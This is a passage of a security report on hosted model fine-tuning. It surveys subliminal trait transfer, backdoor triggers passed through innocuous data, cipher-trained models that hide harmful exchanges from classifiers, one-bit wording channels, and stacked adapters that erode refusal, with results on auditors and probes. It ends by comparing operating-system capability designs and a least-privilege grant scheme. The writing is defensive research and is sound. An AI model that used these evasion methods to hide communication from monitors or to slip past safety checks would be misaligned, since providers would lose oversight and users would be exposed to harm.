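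A common base model also matters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared students with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of the teacher's favorite animal, counting only the students that beat every control:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
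|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Models from different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Many customers of hosted services train one of a provider's models on text that another of the provider's models wrote. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* recommends using a large model's answers to train a smaller one. Judging by the third row, traits would usually pass weakly between models of different sizes.

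Tang and colleagues also found part of the reason a line-by-line filter fails. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

Suppose a biased teacher writes a certain number 1.2% of the time instead of 1%. A list of ten numbers has an 11.4% chance of containing it instead of 9.6%, so one list provides almost no evidence of the bias. In 10,000 lists, the number appears about 1,200 times instead of 1,000, a gap more than six times the usual random variation. A filter that counts across the whole file could detect this, but only if the provider knows how often the number should appear.

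Looking inside the model has not solved the problem either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared a model's internal states on 512 subliminal examples and 512 ordinary ones and found no sign of the animal. The gradients did contain a signal, but it would have been hard to interpret without already knowing the trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing prevention methods also require knowing the trait.

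Ordinary text can carry hidden preferences, as numbers can. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) hid preferences that survived 11 defenses applied to the data, including one that paraphrased every example. Feng and colleagues add that people and language models can often find subtle traces in this text by reading it.

Subliminal learning is still an unreliable tool for attackers. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the basic method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models and failed for complex ideas such as "AI is superior to humans". Nief and colleagues found that the effect usually disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and use. However, *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a hidden trigger and a tendency to hack were transferred, and Askin (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied misalignment that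 passed through seemingly harmless data. Passing a data filter is therefore weak evidence that a training job is safe.

### Figures that training returns

Training services report the loss so that customers can see whether a job is working. A customer who sees the loss for a single answer can calculate the probability the model gives that answer. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.30 means a probability of 10%.

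Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* describes how Tinker returns the log-probability of every token and lets users write their own loss from these values. This reveals little that is secret, because Tinker's models have public weights and anyone with enough hardware could calculate the same values. Gemini's weights are closed, however, and *Fun-tuning* (2025) found that the loss returned by Google's Gemini tuning service tracked log-probabilities that the ordinary Gemini interface did not provide. Attackers could use this information to refine malicious prompts.

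Like the bill in Lampson's account of confinement, the loss is meant to reach the customer but can carry more information than the provider intends. A provider could reduce this by rounding the loss. A loss between 0 and 10 carries up to about 17 bits when reported to four decimal places, and about 7 when reported to one. Rounding would also give honest customers less detail, and a determined customer could recover some of the lost information by running more jobs.

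OpenAI reports which of its 13 safety categories a tuned model failed. This helps honest customers correct their training data, but attackers can also use it to see which part of an attempt to change. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails its safety checks, so repeated attempts cost an attacker little.

### Tests on the finished model

OpenAI tests each tuned model before release in categories that include harassment, self-harm and advice on illicit acts. It blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and blocks it if the rate of harmful answers is too high.

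These tests sometimes stop legitimate work. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a file now failed, although it had once produced an acceptable model with the same settings. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this.

They also miss deliberate attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes eight malicious models made with OpenAI's service, all of which got past its defenses. Many looked fairly safe on standard harmful requests and gave harmful answers only when a request had a particular form.

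They then tried a broader check, in which a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, investigated the whole job. It could read the training file, question the model before and after tuning, and adapt a standard set of harmful requests to whatever it found in the file. The table shows how often it caught a malicious job when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of audits of harmless jobs:

| What the auditor could use | Malicious jobs caught |
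|---|---|
| Questions to the two models | 1.4% |
| Standard harmful requests | 19.4% |
| Training file | 23.1% |
| Training file, questions and adapted harmful requests | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus summaries of the file and a programming tool | 56.2% |

The auditor did best when it could form a suspicion from the file and test it on the model. It caught the subliminal learning job least often. The false-alarm rate is a rough estimate, because 1% was one audit out of 100. Some alarms on harmless jobs were reasonable, since ordinary training can weaken a model's refusals.

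Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would create a lot of work. If 100 of 100,000 jobs were malicious, the auditor would catch about 56 and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. A provider could use the auditor to choose jobs for closer review, but blocking every flagged job would mostly block honest customers.

Checking the finished model without the file works for some hidden traits. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes an auditor that compared a tuned model with others that had no hidden trait. When the trait was a preference for particular words, the auditor separated models with a trait from those without one almost perfectly. It failed completely on the other kind of trait in the study, a behavior not tied to particular words.

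A test before release also comes too late to control what customers see if they can use the model during training. Tinker's users, for example, can collect the model's answers between training steps for reinforcement learning. OpenAI saves usable copies of a model from the last three epochs, so a complete check would have to cover each copy.

### Private codes

A customer can train a model to exchange harmful requests and answers in a private code, so that neither the training file nor the conversation looks harmful to an outsider. The customer and the tuned model then share a secret, as in the confinement problem. The provider wants to keep certain knowledge inside the model but has to let the model's answers reach the customer, so it needs a way to judge those answers.

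*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) compares four ways to do this. The researchers tuned some copies of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for harmless purposes, such as answering questions about proteins, and others to use seven ciphers. Their own defense is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the tuned model's internal state at layer 32 for the last token of the text. It multiplies each number in that state by a fixed weight and adds the results to get a harmfulness score between 0 and 1.

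They trained one probe on several tuned copies, including four that used ciphers. They then tested it on new requests, including requests in three ciphers that it had not encountered. The table gives the range of results across datasets:

| Check | Harmful requests caught, by cipher | Accuracy on models tuned for harmless purposes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0–0.2% | 65.9–99.8% |
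| Separate Claude model | 45.8–100% | 83.0–99.7% |
| The tuned model itself | 87.4–99.9% | 86.0–99.9% |
| Probe | 96.8–100% | 99.6–100% |

The last column combines false alarms with missed harmful requests, because the researchers sent these models both ordinary and openly harmful requests. The probe's combined error rate was at most 0.4%. The paper describes its false-alarm rates as "low to moderate" and shows them only in a chart.

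The probe had the highest worst-case detection rate, 96.8%, but the other two models did better on the cipher that produced it. That cipher was an unfamiliar variant of one from the probe's training, and the Claude model caught every request in it while the tuned model caught 99.7%. When the researchers trained the probe only on plain text, it had limited ability to recognize harm in unfamiliar ciphers. Adding one family of ciphers to the training greatly improved that ability.

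### Checks that training cannot reach

The tuned model did fairly well as a judge because it had learned the code. A provider still cannot trust the model's judgment, because the customer's training can change it just as that training can remove refusal. The attacks in this study did not try to corrupt the judge, so the 87.4% is not a safe minimum.

A separate classifier has the opposite weakness. The customer cannot retrain it, but it has not learned the cipher. The Claude model caught every harmful request in five of the seven ciphers. In the other two, which disguise messages as ordinary writing, it caught 45.8% and 80.7% of harmful requests.

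A provider can reduce this weakness by giving the separate model the training file, because the tuned model learned the code from it. Egler and colleagues' auditor worked out ciphers from examples in the file, then used them to question the tuned model. The auditor still missed many jobs that used ciphers, and a customer could choose a code that is harder to decipher. Newer models are probably better at deciphering, but the cipher study found that larger models are also better at using codes.

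A customer can't change the probe's weights, but training the model can change the internal states that the probe reads. The results across separately tuned copies suggest that the relevant signals usually survive training, as Cao and colleagues also found for uncoded requests. But the researchers did not test adaptive attackers. They found that at least 100 independent directions in the internal states could each reveal harmful requests, and they warn that any single probe may miss some of them. A provider could run several probes, and it should avoid telling customers which requests triggered them, since an attacker could learn from that.

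Davies et al. showed in 2025 that a tuned model can pass on information through its choice between harmless wordings. A classifier that looks for harmful content would miss this because the text contains none. With two possible wordings, each answer carries one bit, so sending a page of 2,000 characters at five bits each would take about 10,000 answers. A provider could limit the rate, as with Lampson's covert channels, but a single bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question.

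A provider can also block the person who sends the requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes blocking individual users of a customer's product after suspicious activity related to biology or chemistry. The customer identifies each user to OpenAI by a code. Training the model does not remove this block, but a blocked user can return under a new account unless the customer prevents it.

### Combined adapters

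Two adapters that each pass a provider's safety test can still be unsafe together. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal score is above zero, and the score for a harmful request starts at 4. Each adapter alone lowers the score by 3, leaving 1, so the model still refuses and the adapter passes. With both attached, the score is −2 and the model complies.

Locket's refusal adapters had the opposite problem, because combining them could make a model refuse everything. The linked edits in *Through the Looking Glass* could also pass if the provider checked each one separately.

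Existing checks on combinations mostly concern quality. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) combines public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only if each one names exactly the right base model and changes the weights enough to matter. One defective adapter had a weight change of size 0.02, compared with 1.07 to 16.62 for the four that passed. In a second set, for a Mistral model, two of four adapters had the right size but came from a different version of the base model. Neither check would stop a well-made adapter that weakens refusal.

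*Palette* (2026) tries to make adapters safe to add. Each one relaxes refusal in a single subject for authorized users, and its training penalizes changes to the model's internal states on other subjects. If D₁ and D₂ are the weight changes from two adapters and h is a layer's input, the combined output is

(W + D₁ + D₂)h = Wh + D₁h + D₂h

For a request about the second subject, D₁h should be close to zero, so the first adapter barely interferes. The paper reports that this also held for subjects outside the training data. However, the method depends on how each adapter was trained, so a provider would have to add the same penalty to customers' training jobs. A customer who controls the data could still look for requests that the penalty does not cover.

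Testing every combination of adapters in advance quickly becomes impractical, since twenty adapters form 190 pairs and more than a million possible sets. A provider can instead test a set when a customer first asks to load it, and again whenever an adapter in the set changes.

OpenAI also lets customers start a new fine-tuning job from a model they have already tuned, so a series of small changes can add up to a large one. A provider that compares each version only with the previous one could approve every step, so it also needs to compare the latest version with the original model.

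## Which restrictions lasted in earlier systems, and which failed?

Operating systems have also had to guard many routes to the same resource, and their history is some evidence of which limits developers accept and attackers fail to break. The table compares seven systems. A kernel is the core of an operating system, with full control of the machine.

| System | What it restricts | Who enforces it | Cost to developers | On by default? | What happened |
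|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeyKOS (1983) | Everything a program can reach | A small kernel | Learning an unfamiliar system | Yes, always | Ran commercially; later systems reused its design |
| seL4 (2009) | Everything a program can reach | A kernel with mathematical proofs | Rare expertise, few ready-made services | Yes, always | Runs in cars, aircraft and defense systems |
| Capsicum (2010) | Access to files, networks and other programs | The FreeBSD kernel | From two lines to hundreds per program | Each program has to opt in | Spreads slowly, one program at a time |
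| CHERI (2010) | The memory each pointer can reach | The processor | Recompiling, small code changes, new chips | Only on CHERI processors | Research boards and small embedded chips |
| Java Security Manager (1996) | Access to files, networks and other resources | Java's own libraries | A full list of permissions per program | Only for programs in web pages | Disabled in 2025 |
| Android install-time permissions (2008) | Phone data and functions | Android | Choosing among more than 100 permissions | Yes | Redesigned in 2015 |
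| eBPF for ordinary users (2016) | Code that users load into the Linux kernel | A verifier that checks the code first | Rewriting code until the verifier accepts it | Access was open | Closed by default since 2022 |

### KeyKOS

Tymshare, the company whose compiler overwrote its own billing file, began work on KeyKOS in 1975 so that customers who distrusted each other could safely share one computer. Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues report in *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* that the system ran customers' work from January 1983. Several machines went more than three years without a logical interruption of service, even through power failures.

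A KeyKOS program has no rights except the capabilities it holds. The kernel stores capabilities separately from data, which prevents programs from forging them and makes it possible to confine a program without reading its code.

In *Security in KeyKOS*, Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues explain how this works with factories like the one that confined Max's calculator. A company owns a secret algorithm, and a customer wants to use it on secret data. The customer first has their own factory inspect the company's factory. The inspection covers only the capabilities that each new copy of the algorithm would receive, which are all in a known place. It checks them for "holes", capabilities through which a copy could affect something outside its compartment.

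Suppose the company's factory contains a capability for the company's own storage account. Each copy could then save the customer's data there. The inspection finds this capability, so the factory fails. If the inspection finds no holes, the customer can have a copy made in their own storage and use it on the secret data.

Some sharing between compartments is harmless, so KeyKOS also has a built-in form of read-only access that works much like a membrane. *KeyKOS Architecture* (Hardy, 1985) describes "sense keys", which weaken every capability that a program reads through them, so the holder can read a whole collection of objects but cannot change any of it.

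Confinement in KeyKOS had limits. In 1986 it depended on about 50,000 lines of trusted code, half of them in the kernel. The tool for reviewing who could reach what existed only as a prototype, so Saltzer and Schroeder's complaint still applied. Timing channels also remained. For example, a program could time its access to a shared page of memory to learn whether another program had recently used it. Rajunas and colleagues thought that other activity on the machine would usually obscure these signals.

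KeyKOS was never widely used, but its design continued in a successor called EROS. EROS redesigned the system and, according to course notes from the University of New South Wales' *Advanced Operating Systems* (2002), added a formal proof of confinement.

### seL4

The seL4 kernel also controls all access with capabilities, but it is smaller than KeyKOS and has far more extensive proofs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts it at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system.

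The proofs build on one another. One shows that the kernel's code does exactly what its specification requires. Others show that the specification protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. For integrity, *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, proves an upper limit on what each program can write and how access rights can change. A final proof shows that the machine code behaves like the source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

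The first proof, completed in July 2009, took 11 person-years and about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. Heiser adds that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a kernel with a specification ten times as long would have taken about 1,100 person-years. This is a strong practical reason to keep the trusted part of a system small.

The seL4 proofs assume that about 340 lines of low-level Arm code, 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware itself are correct, according to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. They also assume that devices with direct memory access behave properly, and they do not cover timing channels. In March 2026 they still applied only to systems that use a single processor core.

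Some of these assumptions turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) described a flaw that let a program crash the whole system on some 32-bit Arm processors. It affected every earlier version, including verified ones. The error was in cache-management code that the proofs had assumed to be correct. A worse flaw let an attacker run code with the kernel's full powers, but only in an x86 configuration that had no proof.

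The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes an x86 crash flaw that went unnoticed from version 4 to version 13 and affected only unverified configurations. The foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the next release fixed more problems in code outside the proofs, some of which Anthropic had reported. This record suggests that the verified code is more reliable than the unverified code and configurations around it.

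Least privilege also reduced the danger of the cache flaw. A program needed several rights over memory at once to trigger it. Two common toolkits for building seL4 systems do not give ordinary components those rights, so those components could not cause the crash even though the kernel was faulty.

A correct kernel enforces whatever connections the designer sets up, including bad ones. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a system built on a verified kernel does not automatically isolate its parts. If a designer gives an untrusted program access to a buffer that contains secrets, the secrets leak even though the kernel's proofs still hold.

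The main difficulty for developers is that seL4 provides so little. It has no file system, networking or device drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Most successful projects either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of the university where they teach. Newer frameworks make development easier. In LionsOS, for example, a designer fixes all connections between components in advance, so developers never handle capabilities directly.

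NIO has sold electric cars that use seL4 since 2024, and autonomous aircraft have used it for years. At the DEF CON security conference in 2021, the US defense research agency DARPA invited visitors to take over a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded. Heiser helped create seL4 and has an interest in its success, but the foundation's list of flaws is unusually frank.

### Capsicum

KeyKOS and seL4 require software written or adapted for a new system. Capsicum adds capabilities to FreeBSD, an existing Unix system. Anderson (2017) explains in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* that users often need finer control than Unix traditionally offers, such as a way to share a single contact.

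A program using Capsicum opens the files and connections it needs, then enters "capability mode". From then on it cannot open anything by name and can use only what it already holds or receives from another program. According to the FreeBSD manual, any programs it starts inherit this mode, and none of them can leave it. A developer can also limit what the program may do with each open file, choosing from about 60 rights.

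Watson, Anderson and colleagues, in *Capsicum*, converted several programs to measure the work involved. They first added only two lines to the network monitor tcpdump. When they inspected the result, they found that it could still read the user's keystrokes, and they added a few more lines to prevent this. Tcpdump also could no longer look up internet names, because it opened the necessary file only after entering capability mode. They fixed this by sending the lookups to a separate service.

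Restricting the compression program gzip took 409 lines of code, an increase of about 16%. The new version initially ran faster than the original, which made the researchers suspicious. They had forgotten to pass the user's compression setting to the restricted part, so it was compressing with the wrong setting.

Capsicum's developers converted their own copy of Google's Chromium browser to use Capsicum with about 100 lines of code. Other ways of restricting Chromium on various systems took between 200 and 22,350 lines. The comparison makes Capsicum look somewhat better than it should, because Chromium's developers had already done the hard work of splitting the browser into separate processes.

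Capsicum has been part of the standard FreeBSD kernel since version 10.0 in 2014. The University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory's *Capsicum* page lists 13 programs that use it, including tcpdump and the program that obtains a computer's network address. The part of the latter program that is exposed to the network can no longer send data to arbitrary destinations.

Capsicum has lasted, but it protects only the programs that developers have converted to use it, and converting a program can still mean redesigning it. The FreeBSD Foundation describes a project to redesign syslogd, which records system messages, because syslogd has to work out from its settings which files and programs it will need. In September 2025, the EuroBSDCon session *Sandbox Your Program Using FreeBSD's Capsicum* was still teaching developers to restructure programs one by one.

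### CHERI

Capsicum cannot protect one part of a process from another. CHERI provides this protection in the processor. The University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began the CHERI project in 2010.

C and C++ programs find data in memory through pointers, which on ordinary processors are plain numbers. If a program reserves 16 bytes and a bug makes it write a seventeenth, it overwrites whatever comes next. Attackers have exploited such bugs for decades. A CHERI pointer is a capability that includes where its memory starts and ends and which operations are permitted. The processor checks these on every access and stops the program at the seventeenth byte. A hidden extra bit marks genuine capabilities, as in the tagged memory that Saltzer and Schroeder described.

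Microsoft's security team estimated in 2020 that CHERI, combined with other defenses, would have stopped at least two-thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019. CHERI does not stop errors in a program's logic or misuse of memory the program is allowed to reach, and it needs software support to catch pointers to memory the program has already freed.

In a 2021 study, Watson and other CHERI researchers adapted about 6 million lines of desktop software by changing only about 1,600 of them (0.026%). But CHERI doubles the size of pointers from 64 to 128 bits, which uses more memory and can slow programs down, and all of the software has to be recompiled.

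The larger obstacle is that CHERI needs new processors. Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, released a prototype board called Morello in 2022. Several companies have since designed CHERI processors for small embedded devices and formed an alliance to promote them. CHERI has succeeded technically, but sixteen years after the project began, mainstream phones, laptops and servers still use processors without it, and its wider adoption remains uncertain.

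### Java's Security Manager

Java's first version, in 1996, included the Security Manager, which protected users from applets, small programs that web pages could download and run. The Security Manager originally let code from the user's own machine use files and the network but denied applets both, according to *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021), the proposal to phase it out.

In Java 1.2, the designers replaced this rule with full least privilege. All code started out untrusted, and users could grant individual permissions to individual pieces of code. In theory this would also limit the damage from bugs in trusted software.

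The new scheme required developers to write a long, exact list of every restricted operation a program used. They had no way to permit everything except one thing. For example, if a developer wanted only to keep a program from reading files outside one directory and granted it permission to read that directory, the Security Manager would block every other restricted operation, such as writing files.

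Libraries made the permission lists longer. Before allowing an operation, the Security Manager checked every piece of code in the chain of calls that led to it. This guarded against confused deputies, because a program without access to a file could not reach it by calling a library that had access. But it also meant a program needed all the permissions of every library it called, unless the library's author wrote special code to run the operation under the library's own permissions.

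Java's own libraries often had to raise their own privileges to do things the calling program had no right to do. For example, when a program asks for the current local time, Java reads an internal time zone file that the program may not be allowed to read. According to Mullan and Buckley's *JEP 486*, more than 1,200 methods (named operations in Java's libraries) had to raise their privileges in this way, and over 1,000 had to check for permissions. The maintainers reviewed every change to these methods, although hardly anyone used the Security Manager.

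The checks were also slow, so the Security Manager was off by default for ordinary programs. Few developers turned it on, and in the maintainers' experience, most of those who did granted their code every permission.

Even a careful list of permissions had gaps. Mullan notes that some permissions let code combine safe steps to produce an effect that should have required a stronger permission. The Security Manager also could not address 19 of the 25 entries on a 2020 industry list of the most dangerous kinds of software flaw. Many modern attacks send malicious data to trusted code, which already has the permissions it needs.

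The Java Security Manager lost its original purpose when browsers stopped supporting applets. When Java 17 began to show warnings in 2021, the maintainers saw hardly any discussion of them. They disabled the component in JDK 24, released in 2025, and advised developers to restrict whole programs from outside with containers or operating system features. This account comes from the maintainers, who wanted to be rid of the code, but the lack of protest supports it.

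### Android's install-time permissions

Android enforced its permissions from outside each app and never switched them off. Until 2015, users saw a list of the permissions an app wanted and could accept them all or not install the app.

For *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues built a tool that compared the permissions an Android app requested with the ones its code could use. About a third of the 940 apps they tested requested more than they needed, though most of these requested only one extra permission.

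Felt and colleagues concluded that most Android developers were trying to follow least privilege and failed partly because of poor documentation. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions. Its documentation listed the required permissions for only 78 operations, but the researchers found 1,259 that checked for a permission. Developers who were unsure had good reason to request extra permissions, because a missing permission could crash the app and an unnecessary one caused no visible problem.

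Users did not correct the developers' mistakes. In a later study, Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to permissions while installing an app.

In 2015, Android 6.0 began requiring apps to ask for sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera or location, while running. Users could refuse a permission and still use the app. Later versions added single-use permissions and withdrew permissions from apps that people had stopped using. In 2022, Android added a photo picker that gives an app only the photos the user selects, so the user's choice works much like a capability.

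Permissions have lasted in a revised form, but asking users to approve a complete list of them in advance failed. Users could not yet know what each permission was for.

### eBPF for ordinary users

eBPF lets people load small programs into a running Linux kernel, for example to filter network traffic. Because these programs run inside the kernel, an error could give an attacker control of the whole machine. Linux therefore examines each program with a verifier before running it. From 2016, ordinary users without administrator rights could load some kinds of eBPF program too.

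The verifier follows every path the program could take and calculates the range of values each number could have. If a program reads from position x in a table of 10 entries, the verifier has to establish that x is always between 0 and 9. This calculation has to be right for every program anyone might submit. Researchers use similar interval arithmetic to certify a box of model weights.

The verifier was wrong several times. In 2017 Jann Horn of Google reported a case in which the verifier and the kernel calculated the same number differently, so code that the verifier had treated as unreachable could run. Any user could exploit this to take over the machine. In 2020 a contestant at the hacking competition Pwn2Own did the same on a standard Ubuntu system, using a different error in the verifier's ranges. Another such error followed in 2021.

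Even a correct verifier would have missed one kind of attack. To save time, modern processors guess which path a program will take and start on it early, and sometimes they start on a path the program can never take. In 2018 Google researchers used eBPF to show that attackers could read secret data from the traces these guesses leave behind. The Linux developers added protections, and since version 5.16, released in January 2022, Linux has also barred ordinary users from loading eBPF programs unless an administrator allows it.

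eBPF itself is thriving among administrators and large companies. Linux withdrew only the promise that the verifier could make code from any stranger safe.

### Do the successes share a cause?

In KeyKOS, seL4, Capsicum and CHERI, the restricted code cannot alter or switch off the mechanism that restricts it. Java's checks ran in the same process as the code they restricted and were spread over more than 1,000 methods. Java's maintainers now recommend imposing restrictions from outside the process.

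But the eBPF verifier was also out of the submitted program's reach, and it still failed, because Linux relied on the verifier's prediction of what the program would do. Once approved, a program ran inside the kernel with little to stop it, so one wrong prediction could give it control of the whole machine. KeyKOS also inspects a program before it starts, but it inspects the program's capabilities, which are easy to list, and the kernel continues to enforce them while the program runs. It therefore matters both where the check happens and whether any protection remains if the check is wrong.

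Limits on what a program can access have a better record than limits on how much it can do. If gzip can access only one input file and one output file, a bug in it can damage only those files, however long it runs. Linux limited ordinary users' eBPF programs to 4,096 instructions, but that was enough for an attack.

KeyKOS is a counterexample because it also limits amounts successfully. Each program draws its processor time from a meter and stops when the meter reaches zero, and a similar account limits its storage. seL4 can likewise limit a network driver to 2 microseconds of processor time in every 10, which leaves 80% for more urgent work. In these cases, the provider of the machine wants to protect the processor time or storage itself. A limit on quantity works when the harm grows in proportion to the quantity, as it does when a program takes too much processor time, but a few instructions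 in the wrong place can do unlimited harm.

Who has to choose the permissions, and what that person needs to know, seems to matter more than how many permissions there are. The Java maintainers blame complexity for what went wrong, and Android's 134 permissions seem to support that explanation. But the number of possible grants can't be the whole explanation, because Capsicum has about 60 rights, and seL4 can grant access to each page of memory separately, which allows a practically unlimited number of combinations. A developer who converts gzip to use Capsicum has to choose rights for a few files in a program they can read from beginning to end. A Java developer had to know everything that other people's libraries did, and an Android user had to judge an app before opening it.

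Safe defaults also appear to matter. KeyKOS and seL4 give a new program no access until someone grants it, and Linux made eBPF safer by changing a default. But a safe default can backfire. Java's Security Manager, once turned on, denied almost everything, which made it so troublesome that nearly everyone left it off.

Capsicum is an exception to this pattern, since a FreeBSD program keeps all of its user's rights until its developer adds the code to give them up. Capsicum probably lasted because a developer can protect one program at a time and benefit without waiting for anyone else. The Security Manager offered no such partial protection. Gradual adoption helps a restriction survive, but it leaves unconverted programs unprotected.

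### What seven cases cannot prove

These explanations are hard to separate. Four properties that a system either has or lacks can combine in 16 ways, and seven systems can cover at most seven of them. The properties also tend to occur together. KeyKOS and seL4 both have external enforcement, limits on reach and safe defaults, so we can't tell from their success which of these mattered most.

The choice of cases also affects the result. All seven are well known, and their outcomes were clear before the comparison began. Many capability systems from the 1970s and 1980s disappeared even though they shared most of KeyKOS's design. Including them would make capability systems look less successful, at least as products.

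Survival is also a rough measure of security. KeyKOS had few users and probably few attackers, whereas a flaw in eBPF could expose a large share of the world's servers. Android's permissions count as a failure in this comparison, yet in their revised form they protect more people than the other systems that restrict whole programs. Some outcomes had causes unrelated to security. The Security Manager lost its main purpose when applets fell out of use, and CHERI's progress depends on whether chipmakers expect customers to pay for it.

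Designers can learn more from the failures than from the successes, because the causes of the failures are specific and well documented. Java's maintainers can identify the methods that had to raise their own privileges, Felt and colleagues counted the unnecessary permissions, and the verifier's errors are public. Designers would need a good reason to expect a different result from a new system that relies on exhaustive lists from developers, advance approval from users, or predictions of what unknown code will do.

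## What would a customization service built on these principles look like?

Suppose a hospital wants a hosted model to write discharge notes in its own format. It has 2,000 approved notes of about 500 tokens each and hires a contractor to run the training. An ordinary staff account would let the contractor do far more than this job requires. A service built on least privilege would instead issue a grant, a record on the provider's server of exactly what its holder may do. The hospital gets one grant and passes a weaker version to the contractor:

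| Clause | Hospital's grant | Contractor's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One exact version | Same |
| Adapter | One slot, rank 8 at most | Same slot |
| Data | One folder of approved notes | Jobs can read the folder, but the contractor can't |
| Loss function | Standard loss, every word weighted equally | Same |
| Training budget | 12 million tokens | 6 million tokens |
| Endpoint | One, for the hospital's records software | None |
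| Expiry | December 31, 2027 | January 31, 2027 |

One pass through the folder uses 1 million tokens, so a run of three passes uses 3 million. The hospital can make four such runs, and the contractor can make two, which count toward the hospital's four.

The grant names an exact model version because an adapter fits only the weights it was trained on. Retiring that version therefore ends the grant early. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, for example, gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

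The contractor has no endpoint because a tuned model can repeat text from its training data, as AWS warns in *Encryption of custom models*. With one, the contractor might extract patient notes from the model without permission to open the folder. The contractor therefore sees only a rounded training loss, and hospital staff read the test notes.

The loss clause has to fix the weighting as well as the formula. Training software can give each word its own weight:

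loss = Σ −wᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to word i. With every w at 1, training makes the approved notes more likely, and with every w at −1 it makes them less likely. A user who can choose new weights at each step can imitate any smooth loss function L that depends only on these probabilities, by setting wᵢ = −∂L/∂(log pᵢ). Tinker's custom losses seem to work this way. According to Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, when a custom loss runs on the user's machine, the server receives only the target words and their weights. A provider that fixed the formula but left the weights open would not have fixed the goal of training.

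### Lending access and ending it

The contractor's requests go through a revocable pair of forwarders, the arrangement Redell described:

contractor → F → R → training server

F accepts only training requests within the contractor's limits. The contractor can choose settings such as the learning rate but can't name a folder. R, which the hospital controls, adds the references to the folder and the adapter slot. The contractor therefore can't make the server train on the hospital's payroll files by typing the files' name, as the Tymshare customer did to reach the billing file.

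To end the contractor's access, the hospital tells R to stop forwarding. The server also has to check the grant before every weight update. A three-pass run with eight notes per update has 750 updates, and a server that checked only at the start would complete them all even if the hospital withdrew access during the run.

Revoking the contractor's access does not undo the training. The hospital has to remove the adapter to do that. Notes the model has already written stay in the patients' records. If confidential text got into the training folder, AWS advises deleting the tuned model, filtering the data and training a new one.

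### Rules and predictions

Ordinary software can enforce all seven clauses exactly, because it only has to compare a request with a stored value. It can do the same for rules about who may train, deploy, share or export a model. This assumes that the server's code is correct and that no route avoids it. But much of what the hospital wants to know is a prediction about behavior:

| Rule the server can enforce | Related prediction that needs testing |
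|---|---|
| Jobs read only the approved folder | The notes in it contain nothing harmful or confidential |
| Training changes only one adapter | The model still refuses harmful requests |
| Training stops at the budget | The model has not memorized patients' details |
| Only the records software can use the endpoint | The notes it receives give the right drug doses |

If staff check 300 new notes and find no wrong doses, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, provided later notes resemble the tested ones. At 1,000 notes a day, that could still mean almost ten wrong doses daily, so doctors would have to keep checking.

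The provider can make a test compulsory by refusing to connect an adapter to the endpoint until the adapter passes. The server enforces that rule exactly, but an adapter that passes may still fail on cases the test did not include.

### What three services grant by default

Thinking Machines, OpenAI and Amazon already enforce some of these clauses. Their defaults differ most in who can use a newly tuned model:

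| Service | Default access | How a customer shares the model | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker | The whole organization, unless the user names a project | Adds people or teams to the model's project | A manager removes them, but copies in other projects remain |
| OpenAI | The project that owns the model | Gives other projects in the organization access to one saved version | An owner deletes the permission |
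| Amazon Bedrock | The account and region where the customer created it | Shares it with another account in the same organization, which must copy it before use | The customer revokes the share |

Thinking Machines' *Tinker* describes a service of the same name built around a few operations. `forward_backward` takes data and a loss function and computes gradients, `optim_step` uses them to change the adapter, and `sample` generates text. Others save and load the results. This leaves a provider with few operations to secure. Because computing a change and applying it are separate calls, a provider could also check each update before applying it and reject any that fell outside an allowed region.

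Tinker's access roles are much coarser than its operations. In Thinking Machines' *Data Model & Permissions*, a project has managers, members and samplers. The sampler role would suit the hospital's records software, since a sampler can use finished models but can't see training runs or continue them. The contractor would have to be a member. A member can train on any data with any supported loss and copy the result to another project where they are also a member.

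The defaults could also allow more access than the hospital intends. A session started without naming a project goes into a shared default project, where every member of the organization can read and change the saved work. If someone has several roles in a project, the most permissive one applies, so making the contractor a sampler doesn't limit their access if they also belong to a team of members. An administrator can make the default project read-only, which forces everyone to name a project. Saved models never expire unless the user sets a limit of between an hour and ten years.

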